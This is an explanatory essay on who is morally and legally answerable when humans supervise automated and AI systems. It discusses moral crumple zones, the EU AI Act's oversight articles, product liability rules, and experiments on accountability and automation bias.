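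Kiener calls this *strict moral answerability*. People are answerable for a harm, even if they weren't at fault, when they caused or contributed to it and had an obligation to guard against that kind of harm. He draws on the legal philosopher John Gardner, who argued that a reason doesn't disappear when someone fails to act on it. A parent who misses a promised trip to the beach should go the next day or, if that is impossible, make up for it or at least apologise. Similarly, after an accident, an explanation or apology may be part of the next best thing to having prevented it.

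Kiener doesn't claim to have proved his view. The philosopher David Shoemaker holds that people are answerable only for what reflects their judgement, and the lorry driver has no judgement to reconsider. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, reply that the driver is answerable because he had an earlier opportunity to respond to the danger, when he checked his brakes and drove carefully. On their view, he is answerable even though he had no chance to save the child when the accident happened.

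The untrained safety driver would therefore owe the injured man an account of what she saw and did. She wouldn't have to explain the software, which is the engineers' job. The engineers, testers, designers and managers are answerable too. Kiener concludes that AI creates an abundance of responsibility instead of a gap. But he finds it impractical to make everyone answer, and arbitrary and unjust to single out a few. When those few are the people nearest the accident, this injustice is close to a moral crumple zone. He suggests that someone can ease the problem by coming forward, which gives others permission to demand answers from that person without treating them unjustly.

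In practice, it may be hard to separate answering for an accident from being blamed for it. A safety driver who expects to face charges has good reason to say nothing, and her lawyer would probably insist on it. Prosecuting the person nearest the accident may therefore deprive the victims of the explanation she could have given them.

#### Answering for instructions given in advance

Baum and colleagues apply strict answerability to people who use AI agents. Checking every action of an agent that handles dozens of emails an hour would remove most of its benefit, so they also want the person in charge to exercise control beforehand. She sets out the agent's purposes, its limits, the considerations it should weigh, and when it must return a decision to her. Afterwards she inspects what it did and revises the instructions.

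Their example is the head of a research group whose agent manages her diary. Each refusal has a sensible reason, but over a week the agent mostly turns away students who need supervision. She owes those students an answer. She can *justify* the pattern by showing that the refusals were right, given her other commitments, or *excuse* it by admitting that her instructions were wrong but showing that she couldn't reasonably have known. If she can do neither, she may deserve blame. If her instructions were reasonable and the agent didn't follow them, the company that supplied it must answer for that failure.

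This is a better basis for judging her than whether she could have stopped a particular email. Luck still plays a part, because her instructions may not cover the case that arises. This standard also fits someone who sets the agent's instructions much better than someone whose employer sets them. An employee with 30 seconds to approve each action may have had no say in those instructions. Baum and colleagues acknowledge that employers can restrict what a person is able to specify, and that impressive records can create an illusion of control. They argue that organisations should postpone using high-risk agents that nobody can oversee effectively.

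### Does the idea of a moral crumple zone excuse too much?

Almost every mistake has causes outside the person who made it, such as fatigue, poor training or a misleading product name. If any such cause were enough to excuse a supervisor, nobody who supervises a machine would ever be at fault, including the driver in Katy, even if prosecutors are right about him. Supervisors who expect to be excused may also watch less carefully, which would put other people at risk. Porter and colleagues use Tempe as an example of unfairly concentrated liability, but they also say plainly that the safety driver had been negligent.

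Part of this objection assumes that there is a fixed amount of responsibility, so that giving more to the maker leaves less for the operator. The philosopher Michael Zimmerman rejected this assumption. Suppose two assassins shoot the same victim at the same moment, and either bullet would have been fatal. Each is fully responsible for the death, but not solely responsible. The French appeal court conflated full and sole responsibility when it held Air France and Airbus "solely and entirely" responsible for the loss of Flight 447, since the companies could be entirely responsible without being solely so.

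Accidents with automated systems are usually less clear-cut, because the crash may require both the software's failure and the driver's lapse. The philosopher Sara Bernstein argues that in such cases responsibility should be proportionate to each person's causal contribution. Kiener replies that if two assassins shoot a victim and it takes both bullets to kill him, each has partly caused a death rather than caused part of one. He holds that both must answer for the whole death, but he accepts that their contributions may affect how much blame they deserve or who should answer first.

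Measuring those contributions is difficult even in theory, because the result depends on what causing something means. An assassin whose bullet was deadly only in combination with another did less than one whose bullet was enough alone, if causing something means transferring energy to it. But he did more if it means making a difference to whether it happens, because the victim would have lived if he hadn't fired. Nobody should expect a precise formula for dividing blame between a driver and a software company.

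Compensation is different because there is a fixed sum to pay. The Benavides jury had to give percentages, and its figure for the driver served partly to divide that sum. Experiments by Meier and colleagues suggest that many people treat blame as a fixed sum too. This may explain why people who want to criticise the maker are tempted to say that the driver did nothing wrong.

A maker's failings can still reduce the operator's blame, but only if they affected what the operator could do or know. The untrained driver has an excuse because she didn't brake as a result of the company's failure to train her. The trained and rested driver was looking at her phone, so if investigators find another fault in the software, the company deserves more blame but she doesn't deserve any less. This partly answers the question Elish left open about how much of the blame the operator should bear. People can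 ask separately what each party could have done, what it should have known and whether it took enough care, instead of dividing up a total. On that approach, it may have been fair to convict Vasquez but unfair that nobody else was prosecuted.

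## What do laws put on the supervisor, and what on the maker?

Some laws require a human to supervise an automated system, and others determine who pays when the system causes harm. These laws work separately, though people often discuss both as ways of keeping humans responsible. A hospital that follows every rule about supervising its software can still owe a patient compensation, and a carmaker can owe millions for a system that no oversight rule covers. Supervisors required by law also get no automatic protection from lawsuits by people the system injures.

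### Rules that require a human

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 documents from around the world on how people should oversee the algorithms that governments use. Twenty-three were laws or bills, eight were official guidance, and ten concerned controversial American tools that predict crime or child neglect. He found three approaches:

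- Twenty documents restrict decisions that a machine makes on its own. The best known is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law.
- Fourteen emphasise that a human keeps the discretion to depart from the algorithm's output.
- Seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". The person must be able to overrule the algorithm, understand how it works, and weigh other relevant information.

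Green argues that none of these approaches works reliably. An agency can avoid a restriction on fully automated decisions by having someone approve each decision without reviewing it. Discretion to overrule the software helps only if people know when to use it. Police officers in London using live facial recognition judged the computer's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges have often detained people whose risk scores favored release, and they have treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Some guidance on meaningful oversight recommends explaining the algorithm's output to people, but explanations can make them trust a wrong answer more.

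If people can't catch a system's errors, a rule requiring them to catch those errors makes a faulty system look safe. In Green's main example, the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled in 2016 that judges could consult a commercial risk score called COMPAS when sentencing, provided they used their own discretion. The court upheld one man's sentence because the judge would have imposed it without the score. Green points out that the score is useful only if it changes some sentences, but then the court's worries about error and bias return.

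These rules also move accountability from the officials and companies who chose the algorithm to the employees who use it. In Detroit, police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match. Representatives of the three companies behind the system blamed the officers. The police chief said "it wasn't facial recognition that failed", and the detective and a commanding officer faced discipline. The chief had himself admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Green accepts that the officers should have investigated more thoroughly, so they had more control than most people in a moral crumple zone, but they hadn't decided that detectives should use the system.

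Green goes further and argues that the shift in accountability would be harmful even if human oversight worked. This argument is less convincing, because if reviewers reliably caught mistakes, it would be reasonable to ask them about the ones they missed, as long as the head of the agency still had to explain why it bought the system.

Human review also sometimes helps. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) describes a Michigan system that accused people of unemployment fraud and took money from their wages and tax refunds without any human involvement. An audit found that 93 per cent of its accusations were wrong, compared with 44 per cent when a person had reviewed the case. The reviewed cases may have been different to begin with, so review may not explain the whole difference. An agency that gets almost half its reviewed accusations wrong still needs a better system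 more than another reviewer.

### What is the human there to do?

Crootof, Kaminski and Price, who are American law professors, complain that policymakers often add a human to a system without deciding what the human is for. They list nine possible roles:

| Role | Purpose of having a human |
|---|---|
| Corrective | To catch outputs that are wrong, biased or unsuitable for the case |
| Resilience | To take over or shut the system down in an emergency |
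| Justificatory | To give reasons for a decision |
| Dignitary | To treat the person affected as a person and not as data |
| Accountability | To bear liability or criticism |
| Stand-in | To show that someone has done something about the risks |
| Friction | To slow the process down |
| "Warm body" | To preserve a human job |
| Interface | To connect the system with the people who use it |

One person can have several of these roles, and each needs different working conditions. A supermarket attendant who supervises ten self-checkout tills is supposed to catch missed age checks, help confused customers and answer for every sale. She needs fewer tills and a screen that warns her if she is to catch the missed checks, but her employer can make her answerable for every sale just by putting her name on the rota. A law that requires "human oversight" without specifying a role lets the employer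 choose the cheaper arrangement.

Crootof and colleagues think it can be legitimate to hold the human responsible if that person has the power, information, judgement and time to make the final decision. These conditions are close to effective control. A person who lacks them may become a "liability sponge", a term borrowed from Elish and Hwang. Crootof and colleagues use "moral crumple zone" more narrowly, for someone who absorbs liability in a way that protects someone or something else.

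A military example is the destroyer USS *John S. McCain*, which collided with another ship in August 2017, killing ten sailors. The ship's new navigation system had been unreliable, so the captain ran it in manual mode. He didn't know that this removed several safeguards and let sailors transfer the steering between stations without realising it. The screen showed which station was steering, but in such small type that neither helmsman noticed. The Navy charged the captain with homicide, but he eventually pleaded guilty only to dereliction of duty. The Navy then committed nearly half a billion dollars to installing a modified version of the same system on other destroyers, and later, after surveying its crews, decided to replace the touchscreen controls with physical ones.

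Some laws leave people free in principle to disagree with an algorithm but give them a strong reason not to. Many American states require doctors to consult a drug-monitoring algorithm before they prescribe opioids. The company that makes it insists that its score doesn't replace a doctor's diagnosis. But a doctor who prescribes opioids to a patient with a high-risk score may face prosecution for overprescribing, even though researchers worry that the algorithm misclassifies cancer patients as people collecting prescriptions from several doctors.

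### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 has the most detailed general rules on human oversight. They apply to "high-risk" systems, including many used in recruitment, education and credit scoring. They do not directly govern driver assistance, because cars have their own EU safety rules.

Article 14 sets requirements for the *provider*, usually the company that develops the system. It must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to this task must be able to:

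- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it isn't working properly;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- ignore, override or reverse the output;
- stop the system safely.

Article 26 requires the *deployer*, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training, and authority" and to give them the support they need. Together, the two articles cover information, skill and authority, which are three of the four things that effective control takes. Neither explicitly mentions the fourth, time. A court might decide that a supervisor with 30 seconds for each decision lacks the necessary support, but an employer could dispute what "support" means.

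A stricter rule covers systems that identify people remotely, such as facial recognition. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Lawmakers can exempt police and border authorities from this rule where they consider it disproportionate, so it might not prevent a wrongful arrest like the one in Detroit.

Providers and deployers that break these rules risk fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small firms. The Act sets no fine for an employee who supervises badly, but it also doesn't protect the employee from a negligence claim or criminal charge under national law. It doesn't compensate people harmed by the system.

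#### Dividing the duty

Crootof and colleagues criticised the 2021 draft of the Act because it made nobody responsible for the human and the machine as a combined system. Providers had to design for oversight, but deployers only had to follow the provider's instructions. Deployers did not have to train the overseer, give her authority or keep her from getting too tired. Crootof and colleagues also warned that listing so many abilities the overseer should have might overload her or set her up for blame. Article 26 of the final Act answers part of this criticism by requiring training and authority, but the Act still divides responsibility for the combined system between two organisations.

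Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, identify a problem with this division. To their knowledge, Article 14 is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias, but it explicitly requires only the provider to make overseers aware of that bias. The provider controls the screen design and the instructions, while the deployer controls other causes of automation bias, such as workload, training and the working environment. Even if a provider warned radiologists about automation bias on every screen, a hospital could still contribute to it by giving them twice as many scans as they can read properly.

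Laux and Ruschemeier think deployers probably share the duty, because lawmakers who named automation bias can hardly have meant the training in Article 26 to leave it out. They also worry that providers will try to meet the duty just by adding a warning, which they think isn't enough because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective. The Volvo experiment supports them, since instructions and reminders did not stop some drivers from crashing.

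A regulator would also struggle to prove that automation bias had occurred. One bad approval might be an ordinary mistake, so an investigator needs a pattern. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on psychologists who review the working conditions and records, such as the time of each approval. If those records showed 960 approvals in an eight-hour shift, they would be strong evidence against the employer. The employer could also use them against the employee, as proof that she hadn't read what she approved.

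The correct decision may be uncertain too. Suppose ten men and ten women apply for a job, and recruitment software selects four men and three women for interview. The women's selection rate is 75 per cent of the men's. If the provider has said each group's rate should be at least 80 per cent of the highest, the result looks unfair. But EU discrimination law doesn't rely on a fixed percentage, and the person overseeing the software may look at the applications and reasonably conclude that the result was fair. It is then hard to tell whether she was biased towards the machine or exercised her judgement.

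The Act includes a warning to overseers about trusting the machine too much, but none about trusting it too little. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that this may reflect a preference for human autonomy, even if it leads to some human mistakes. A provider might therefore design its system to encourage people to overrule it. If the system is usually right, the deployer and the people affected would suffer from the extra errors.

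#### Systems that escape the rules

A provider may decide that its system isn't high-risk, even in a sensitive field such as education, if the system poses no significant risk of harm. One ground is that the system checks a human assessment already made and isn't meant to replace or influence it without proper human review. Laux and Ruschemeier object that automation bias may lead the reviewer to follow the system anyway. The provider makes this classification itself before selling the product, and if it decides that the system isn't high-risk, Article 14 doesn't apply. A provider that relies on the promise of human review can therefore avoid the rules intended to make that review work.

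European privacy law makes it harder for European companies to use the rubber stamp that Green describes. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily enough. The court looked at what determined the outcome, not just at who had formal authority over it. Laux and Ruschemeier infer that a company could satisfy both oversight articles of the AI Act and still have made an automated decision under the GDPR.

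AI agents fit the AI Act less well. Baum and colleagues point out that the usual models of human oversight depend on identifiable moments when someone can intervene, whereas an agent may take a long series of small steps. They argue that the advance instructions they recommend could count as oversight under Article 14, but no court has settled this.

The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them shortly beforehand. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed fields such as recruitment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law. Until those dates, Articles 14 and 26 give supervisors no enforceable protection.

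### Rules that decide who pays

Four recent laws and proposals show how differently legislators treat systems that a human has to supervise:

| Law | Position in October 2026 | Does it reach a system that a human must supervise? |
|---|---|---|
| EU Product Liability Directive | Member states must adopt it by 9 December 2026 | Yes |
| EU AI Liability Directive | The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 | It would have excluded AI that only advised a human |
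| California's AB 316 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Yes, but the maker can still blame the supervisor |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Passed, with full implementation planned for the second half of 2027 | Its immunity for the person in the driving seat does not |

#### Product liability in the EU

The Product Liability Directive makes a manufacturer liable for injuries from a defective product, even if the manufacturer was not at fault. The new version replaces a 1985 law and will cover products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It explicitly includes software. For patients in the EU, this removes one of the obstacles that Lawton and colleagues identified for patients in England, where an older statute still applies.

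Suppose software recommends ten times the correct dose of insulin, and a hurried doctor approves it. If the software is defective, the patient can claim full compensation from the company that made it. The company can't reduce the payment by pointing to the doctor's mistake, although national law may let it recover some of the money from the doctor or hospital afterwards. But if the supervisor is injured, a court can reduce or reject her claim because of her own fault, much as comparative fault would have reduced a claim by the driver in the Benavides case.

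Under the directive, a product may be defective even if its maker has told people to supervise it. It is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court considers the instructions, but also how people can reasonably be expected to use the product. According to the directive's introductory text, foreseeable use can include some misuse, such as losing concentration while operating a machine. A maker therefore can't assume that telling users to "keep watching at all times" will protect it, though it can still argue that a particular user's behaviour was unreasonable.

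The directive also helps injured people prove their case. A court can order a company to disclose what it knows, and can presume that the product was defective if the company refuses or if the product broke a mandatory safety rule intended to prevent that kind of harm. An injured person could probably use the second presumption against a provider that ignored Article 14 of the AI Act, so an oversight rule would help decide who pays. The postponement of Article 14 delays that possibility too.

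The directive provides compensation for death, injury, and some damage to property and data, but not for discrimination or purely financial loss. A job applicant unfairly rejected by recruitment software would have to rely on other laws.

#### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The European Commission proposed a second directive in 2022 to help people who claimed that someone's negligence had led an AI system to harm them. It would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that the defendant's fault had caused what the AI did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

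The proposal's withdrawal matters less to supervisors than it may seem, because its introductory text excluded cases in which AI only gave information or advice and a human then made the decision. The Commission reasoned that tracing such harm to a human act was no harder than usual. This is true if the aim is to find the last person who acted. But a patient who wants to show that bad software misled the doctor faces much the same technical difficulty as someone harmed directly by an AI system.

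#### California's AB 316

Under AB 316, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't escape liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law's definition of AI includes systems with different levels of autonomy, so the law also covers systems that a human supervises.

AB 316 does much less to stop a company from blaming a human. Defendants can still argue about causation, whether they could have foreseen the harm, and the fault of other people. In the Benavides case, Tesla argued that the driver had caused the crash, not that Autopilot had acted on its own, so a law like AB 316 would not have ruled out its defence. The law also applies to people who use AI, so a supervisor who is sued can't rely on the machine's autonomy either. She can still argue that she took reasonable care or that the maker was at fault.

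#### The UK Automated Vehicles Act

The UK law gives the person in the driving seat much stronger protection, but only in a car that doesn't need watching. The government can authorise a vehicle as self-driving if it can travel safely and legally without anyone monitoring it or the road in order to intervene. While the system is driving, the person who could take control is called the *user-in-charge*, and generally can't be guilty of an offence because of how the car drives. A company, the *authorised self-driving entity*, must answer to regulators for the car's behaviour.

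The protection can end at a handover. The car may signal the user-in-charge to take control, but it must allow enough time to prepare. A user-in-charge who hasn't taken over when that time runs out can become responsible for how the car is driven. The Act therefore treats time to prepare as part of what makes it fair to return responsibility to a human. The oversight articles of the EU AI Act don't do this explicitly.

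A driver using level 2 assistance gets none of this immunity, because they must monitor the road. If Rafaela Vasquez had been supervising a test car in Britain, the Act would not have protected her either, since her job was to watch and intervene. This limit is defensible, because a driver who is supposed to be watching can sometimes prevent a crash. But it means the immunity doesn't protect the drivers most likely to end up in a moral crumple zone. They may benefit more from another part of the Act, which makes it an offence to market a car in a way likely to confuse people about whether it can drive itself.

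Compensation works differently. Under a 2018 Act, the insurer pays people injured by an authorised vehicle that was driving itself, and can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, including the manufacturer. The victim doesn't have to prove a software defect first. This scheme also excludes cars that a human must supervise.

### Why it matters who pays

*Humans Outside the Loop*, an article in the Yale Journal of Law and Technology, argues that existing liability rules and contracts distance the companies that create AI products from the harm those products cause. It proposes shifting liability from the humans in the loop to those outside it. This could be fairer to supervisors and could also reduce harm.

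Suppose an automated system will cause harm worth 100 on average. The maker can spend 20 on better sensors, which would remove 80 of the harm. The supervisor can spend 20 on extra training and rest, which would remove only 5. Whoever is liable pays for all the harm that remains, and each spends money only if it saves them more than it costs.

| Who is liable | Maker spends | Supervisor spends | Harm that remains | Total cost |
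|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the supervisor | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Only the maker | 20 | 0 | 20 | 40 |

If only the supervisor pays for the harm, she won't spend 20 to save 5, and the maker has no financial reason to do anything. If the maker pays, it spends 20 to save 80, which lowers the total cost from 100 to 40 without making anyone more careful by nature or more concerned for other people. Forcing both to take precautions would raise the total to 55, with each spending 20 and 15 in harm remaining.

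The maker doesn't need to bear all the liability to have a reason to add the sensors. If it bore a quarter, adding them would save it exactly the 20 they cost. In this example, it would therefore have enough reason to add them if juries regularly put a third of the fault on the maker, as the Benavides jury did, as long as victims sued and collected. Many don't sue, and those who do may be unable to prove a defect, so the share a maker expects to pay can be much lower than the share a jury would assign.

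#### Wouldn't buyers demand the safer product?

An economist might object that it makes no difference who is liable. If the supervisor buys the system herself and knows she will have to pay for the harm, the better sensors are worth 80 to her. She would therefore pay an extra 20 for them, and the maker would add them to win her business. The total cost would again be 40.

This works only if the buyer knows the risk and can choose between products. A car buyer can't easily compare how often two driver-assistance systems fail to detect a stationary lorry. She may also expect to supervise the car better than other people do, and so undervalue a feature that compensates for her inattention.

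Even a well-informed buyer has too little reason to protect bystanders. A pedestrian has no say in which system a stranger's car uses. If the buyer expects to bear only 10 of the harm because the rest falls on other people, the sensors are worth 8 to her, and she won't pay 20 for them. Making her liable for all the harm would help in theory, but few drivers could pay the damages for a death themselves, and her insurer may not lower her premium for choosing better sensors.

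Employees usually don't choose the system. A radiologist, for example, may be blamed for errors involving software that her hospital bought. She could ask for higher pay to cover the risk or work somewhere else, but she would need to know how often the software fails and have an employer willing to negotiate. If the employer shared her liability, it might pay for a safer system, though insurance and contracts can weaken that incentive. The employer also can't serve a criminal sentence or lose a medical licence for her.

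### The case against putting too much on the maker

Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* reports that people who support more liability for AI companies hope it will create a "race to the top" in safety, and grants that they have a point. But heavy liability could also keep useful technology off the market.

Suppose that drivers without assistance would cause harm of 150, and that the maker's system, with the better sensors, would reduce this to 20. Society would avoid harm of 130 by spending 20 on the sensors. But if the maker has to pay for everything that goes wrong, it must add at least 40 to the price to cover the sensors and the remaining harm. It gets no payment for the crashes it prevents, because nobody can identify the pedestrians who would otherwise have died. Some buyers will choose a cheaper car without the system, and other people will bear most of the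 extra danger.

This is a reason to make people who drive without assistance pay for more of the harm they cause, or to limit the maker's liability to harm that a reasonable design would have prevented. It isn't a good reason to make the supervisor pay for all the harm. In the earlier example, the sensors weren't built under that rule.

Heavy maker liability could also make supervisors careless. This costs little when a supervisor can prevent only 5 of the harm, but sometimes she can do much more. Change the example so that the maker can spend 20 to remove 50, while the supervisor can spend 5 to remove 30, perhaps by putting her phone away:

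| Who is liable | Who takes precautions | Harm that remains | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the supervisor | The supervisor | 70 | 75 |
| Only the maker | The maker | 50 | 70 |
| Each pays half | Both | 20 | 45 |

Sharing liability between the maker and the supervisor now gives the best result, because both can easily prevent harm. The right division therefore depends on what each could have done to prevent it, which also matters in deciding how much blame each deserves. But fair blame depends on how a particular person behaved, whereas a liability rule has to give reasonable incentives to thousands of makers and supervisors.

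Drivers also have reasons to be careful that don't depend on who pays. They may be injured, and a reckless driver can go to prison whatever the manufacturer owes. So making manufacturers pay more for crashes probably wouldn't make most drivers stop watching the road, although it might affect someone who already trusts the car too much. People who approve decisions from an office have fewer of these reasons. A reviewer who wrongly cuts off a patient's nursing care faces no physical danger, and if her employer pays every claim and never asks how she reached her decisions, she has little reason beyond her conscience to read the next file properly.

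## What would make a supervisor's accountability real?

Liability rules give companies and supervisors a financial reason to be careful, but they don't ensure that anyone can answer for a decision. The case for making a human answerable is that a person can refuse an instruction, explain a decision, answer questions about a mistake, learn from it and be penalized for it.

An AI system can do some of this in a limited way. It can decline a request or produce an explanation, and its developers can retrain it. But the explanation may not describe what produced the output, and nobody can usefully fine or dismiss software. Baum and colleagues add that a manager can ask an employee whether she sees why a task matters, and correct her if she doesn't. A similar conversation with an AI agent is not guaranteed to change its later behavior.

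### What a person needs in order to answer

The Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov is the usual example of a valuable refusal. In September 1983 an early-warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles, and he correctly told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He thought a real attack would involve far more missiles, he knew the system was new, and ground radar had not confirmed a launch. His case shows what a sensible refusal takes, because an officer without that knowledge or a second source of information could only have guessed. But people remember Petrov because he was right, so his case isn't evidence that refusing is usually wise.

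Supervisors need access to the evidence behind a decision to explain it, and they need feedback to learn. If an insurer never tells its reviewers which denials were overturned on appeal, a reviewer can do the job for ten years without finding out what she gets wrong.

Questioning a supervisor works only if someone has the standing to ask and she can answer honestly without ruining herself. A penalty is fair only if she had effective control, and it prevents further harm only if it falls on someone who can change how the work is done. Disciplining a reviewer for errors she had no time to find leaves the next reviewer with the same problem.

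### Do people check more when they must justify themselves?

Many managers assume that people supervise better when they know they will have to answer for the result. The psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested this with a computer task that simulates some of the work of flying an airliner.

*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment that did not yet involve accountability. Eighty students used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching a map and a set of gauges, and pressed buttons when certain events occurred. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. The researchers told these students that the aid could be wrong but that the other instruments never were.

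The aid gave no prompt on six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these, compared with 0.18 for students who never had an aid. The aid's recommendation contradicted the instruments on six other events, and students followed it on an average of 3.92 of them. Nearly a quarter followed it all six times. The aid still helped overall: students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for the others.

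In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick told some students that they would have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions, and others that they would have to justify their performance on narrower goals such as speed. A control group did not have to justify anything. Those accountable for overall performance or accuracy missed fewer events and followed fewer wrong recommendations.

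Few researchers have tried to repeat this. Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, found only one other published experiment on accountability and automation, *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* (Shah and Bliss, 2017). In it, 52 students identified targets in simulated combat with an aid that was right either 60 or 80 per cent of the time. Students made more mistakes with the less reliable aid, unless they had to account for their performance.

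In both experiments a researcher was present as an authority figure, but few supervisors work beside one. Wilkins therefore had 40 people play a simulation with no authority figure present. The results seem to be those later published in *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing* (León, Chiou and Wilkins, 2021). Half the participants expected an interview afterwards, and they behaved differently towards their automated partner than the other half did. But Wilkins had told the other half that nobody was collecting data, which may have made them careless, so the difference is hard to attribute to accountability alone.

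The results for professionals are less encouraging. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias*, put airline pilots through simulated flights and found that making them accountable had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who said they *felt* accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but this may be because conscientious pilots are more likely both to feel accountable and to work carefully. Pilots already risk losing their licences in their jobs, so having to explain themselves to a psychologist probably adds little pressure.

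Telling people that they are responsible may achieve even less. In *Check the box!* (Kupfer and colleagues, 2023), 93 people used an AI-based dashboard to select job applicants. Participants warned about possible system errors checked the underlying information more thoroughly, but those told only that the decision was their responsibility did not. An employer who writes "you remain responsible for the final decision" at the top of a screen is giving something closer to the second instruction, and nobody in that group expected to explain a particular choice to anyone.

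None of these experiments tested people working with a current AI model. Shaw and Nave's chatbot study came closer, but its participants didn't have to justify their answers.

### Answering for results, methods or speed

A person held accountable for accuracy has a reason to check the gauges before pressing a button. Accountability for speed is a reason to skip that check, especially when the aid is usually right. The aid in Skitka's study gave correct recommendations 94 per cent of the time, so a student who followed it instantly would have seemed both quick and competent.

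A supervisor's accuracy can be judged by whether her decision turned out well (*outcome accountability*) or by how she reached it (*process accountability*). Outcomes matter most to the people affected, but she may not control them. If she expects blame for any bad result, her safest choice is the one that is easiest to defend, and the mock-juror studies suggest that this is often to agree with the AI.

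Process accountability rewards a supervisor for something she can control, such as reading the file before deciding. It can also turn into paperwork, where she ticks a box to confirm that she has considered all the evidence. An auditor will learn more by reading ten of her decisions and asking her what she saw in each file than by counting ticked boxes.

Who the supervisor answers to also matters. Wilkins cites a 1999 review by Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock, which found that accountability helps most when people know before they decide that they will have to justify themselves, but don't know what their audience wants to hear. If they do know, they tend to say what the audience wants. A reviewer whose manager dislikes overturned denials may therefore get better at justifying denials without getting better at judging claims.

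Accountability doesn't improve every kind of judgement. *Testing Education and Accountability as Moderators of the Self-Interest Bias* (2025) found that neither outcome nor process accountability improved people's moral judgements, and cites a meta-analysis in which accountability alone was not a powerful motivator of performance. Moral judgements about other people are very different from checking a gauge, but an employer still can't assume that adding an interview will repair a badly designed job.

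### When punishment hides mistakes

People who expect punishment for mistakes also have a reason to hide them. In autumn 1974 a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, misunderstood an instruction, descended too early and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots but had no established way to warn other airlines. Six weeks later, TWA Flight 514 hit the mountain after a similar misunderstanding, killing all 92 people on board.

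The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a reporting programme the following year. Pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA began to receive the reports instead. NASA removes identifying details before sharing what it learns. A pilot who reports an inadvertent violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty from the FAA. This protection does not cover accidents, crimes or deliberate violations.

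Safety specialists call the wider principle *just culture*. The EU's 2014 regulation on reporting aviation incidents describes it as not punishing people for decisions "commensurate with their experience and training", while not tolerating gross negligence, wilful violations or destructive acts. Under that standard, the untrained safety driver in the delivery-van example would keep her job, but the trained and rested driver who picked up her phone might lose hers.

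Denmark provides evidence that controllers report more incidents when they are protected from punishment. In 2001 it passed a law that let air traffic controllers report incidents confidentially and without punishment. Its air traffic service received 980 reports in the first year, up from 15 the year before, according to *A Roadmap to a Just Culture*, published by the Global Aviation Information Network in 2004. In the Netherlands, reporting seems to have fallen after prosecutors charged three controllers over a 1998 near-collision at Schiphol airport. The safety researcher Sidney Dekker cites a drop of about half.

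The Danish figures show that controllers became more willing to report problems, but they don't show whether flights became safer. Pilots and controllers choose what to report, so the number of reports about a problem doesn't reveal how common it is. Reports can also be too vague to help, as were many of those about lost airspeed readings before the Flight 447 crash.

Somebody also has to decide which mistakes were honest. If the company that designed the job decides, it can describe a predictable lapse as gross negligence. Confidentiality also disadvantages victims, because a report without names may help other pilots, but an injured passenger then has nobody to question. This is one reason to protect reports of near misses more strongly than reports of accidents.

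Office work rarely has a comparable reporting scheme. A claims reviewer who reports that she approved forty denials without reading them is confessing to misconduct, probably to the manager who set her quota. Wrongful denials are also much less visible than near-collisions, and the patient may never appeal. A scheme for reviewers would therefore need an independent body to receive reports, as NASA does for aviation, and a way to find mistakes that nobody has noticed.

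### Monitoring, approving and acting with advice

How much a supervisor can fairly answer for depends partly on who has to act. Consider three ways of dividing the work:

| The human's role | What happens if the human does nothing | What it takes to prevent a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Monitors a system that acts | The system carries on | Noticing the problem and intervening in time |
| Approves proposals one by one | The proposal waits | Finding the error before approving |
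| Acts, with the system's advice | No action is taken | Forming a judgement that doesn't depend on the advice |

Supervisors who only monitor a machine have the least control, since a moment's inattention has the same effect as consent. Baum and colleagues use the engineer Thomas Sheridan's classic description of the supervisor's job, which divides it into planning the task, teaching the machine, monitoring it, intervening, and learning from the result. In a highly automated process, most of the supervisor's influence lies in the planning, teaching and learning.

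A growing queue puts pressure on a supervisor to approve proposals, even though requiring her approval looks safer because nothing should happen until she agrees. If she has to explain rejections but not approvals, approving also becomes easier.

A person who acts herself, using the system only for advice, has the strongest claim to be in control, because she must at least know what the decision is to carry it out. But Skitka's students pressed every button themselves and still followed wrong advice about two times in three. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* compared three aids that automated different amounts of a task. Automation bias appeared with all three, although only the most automated aid made it harder for people to go back to doing the work by hand.

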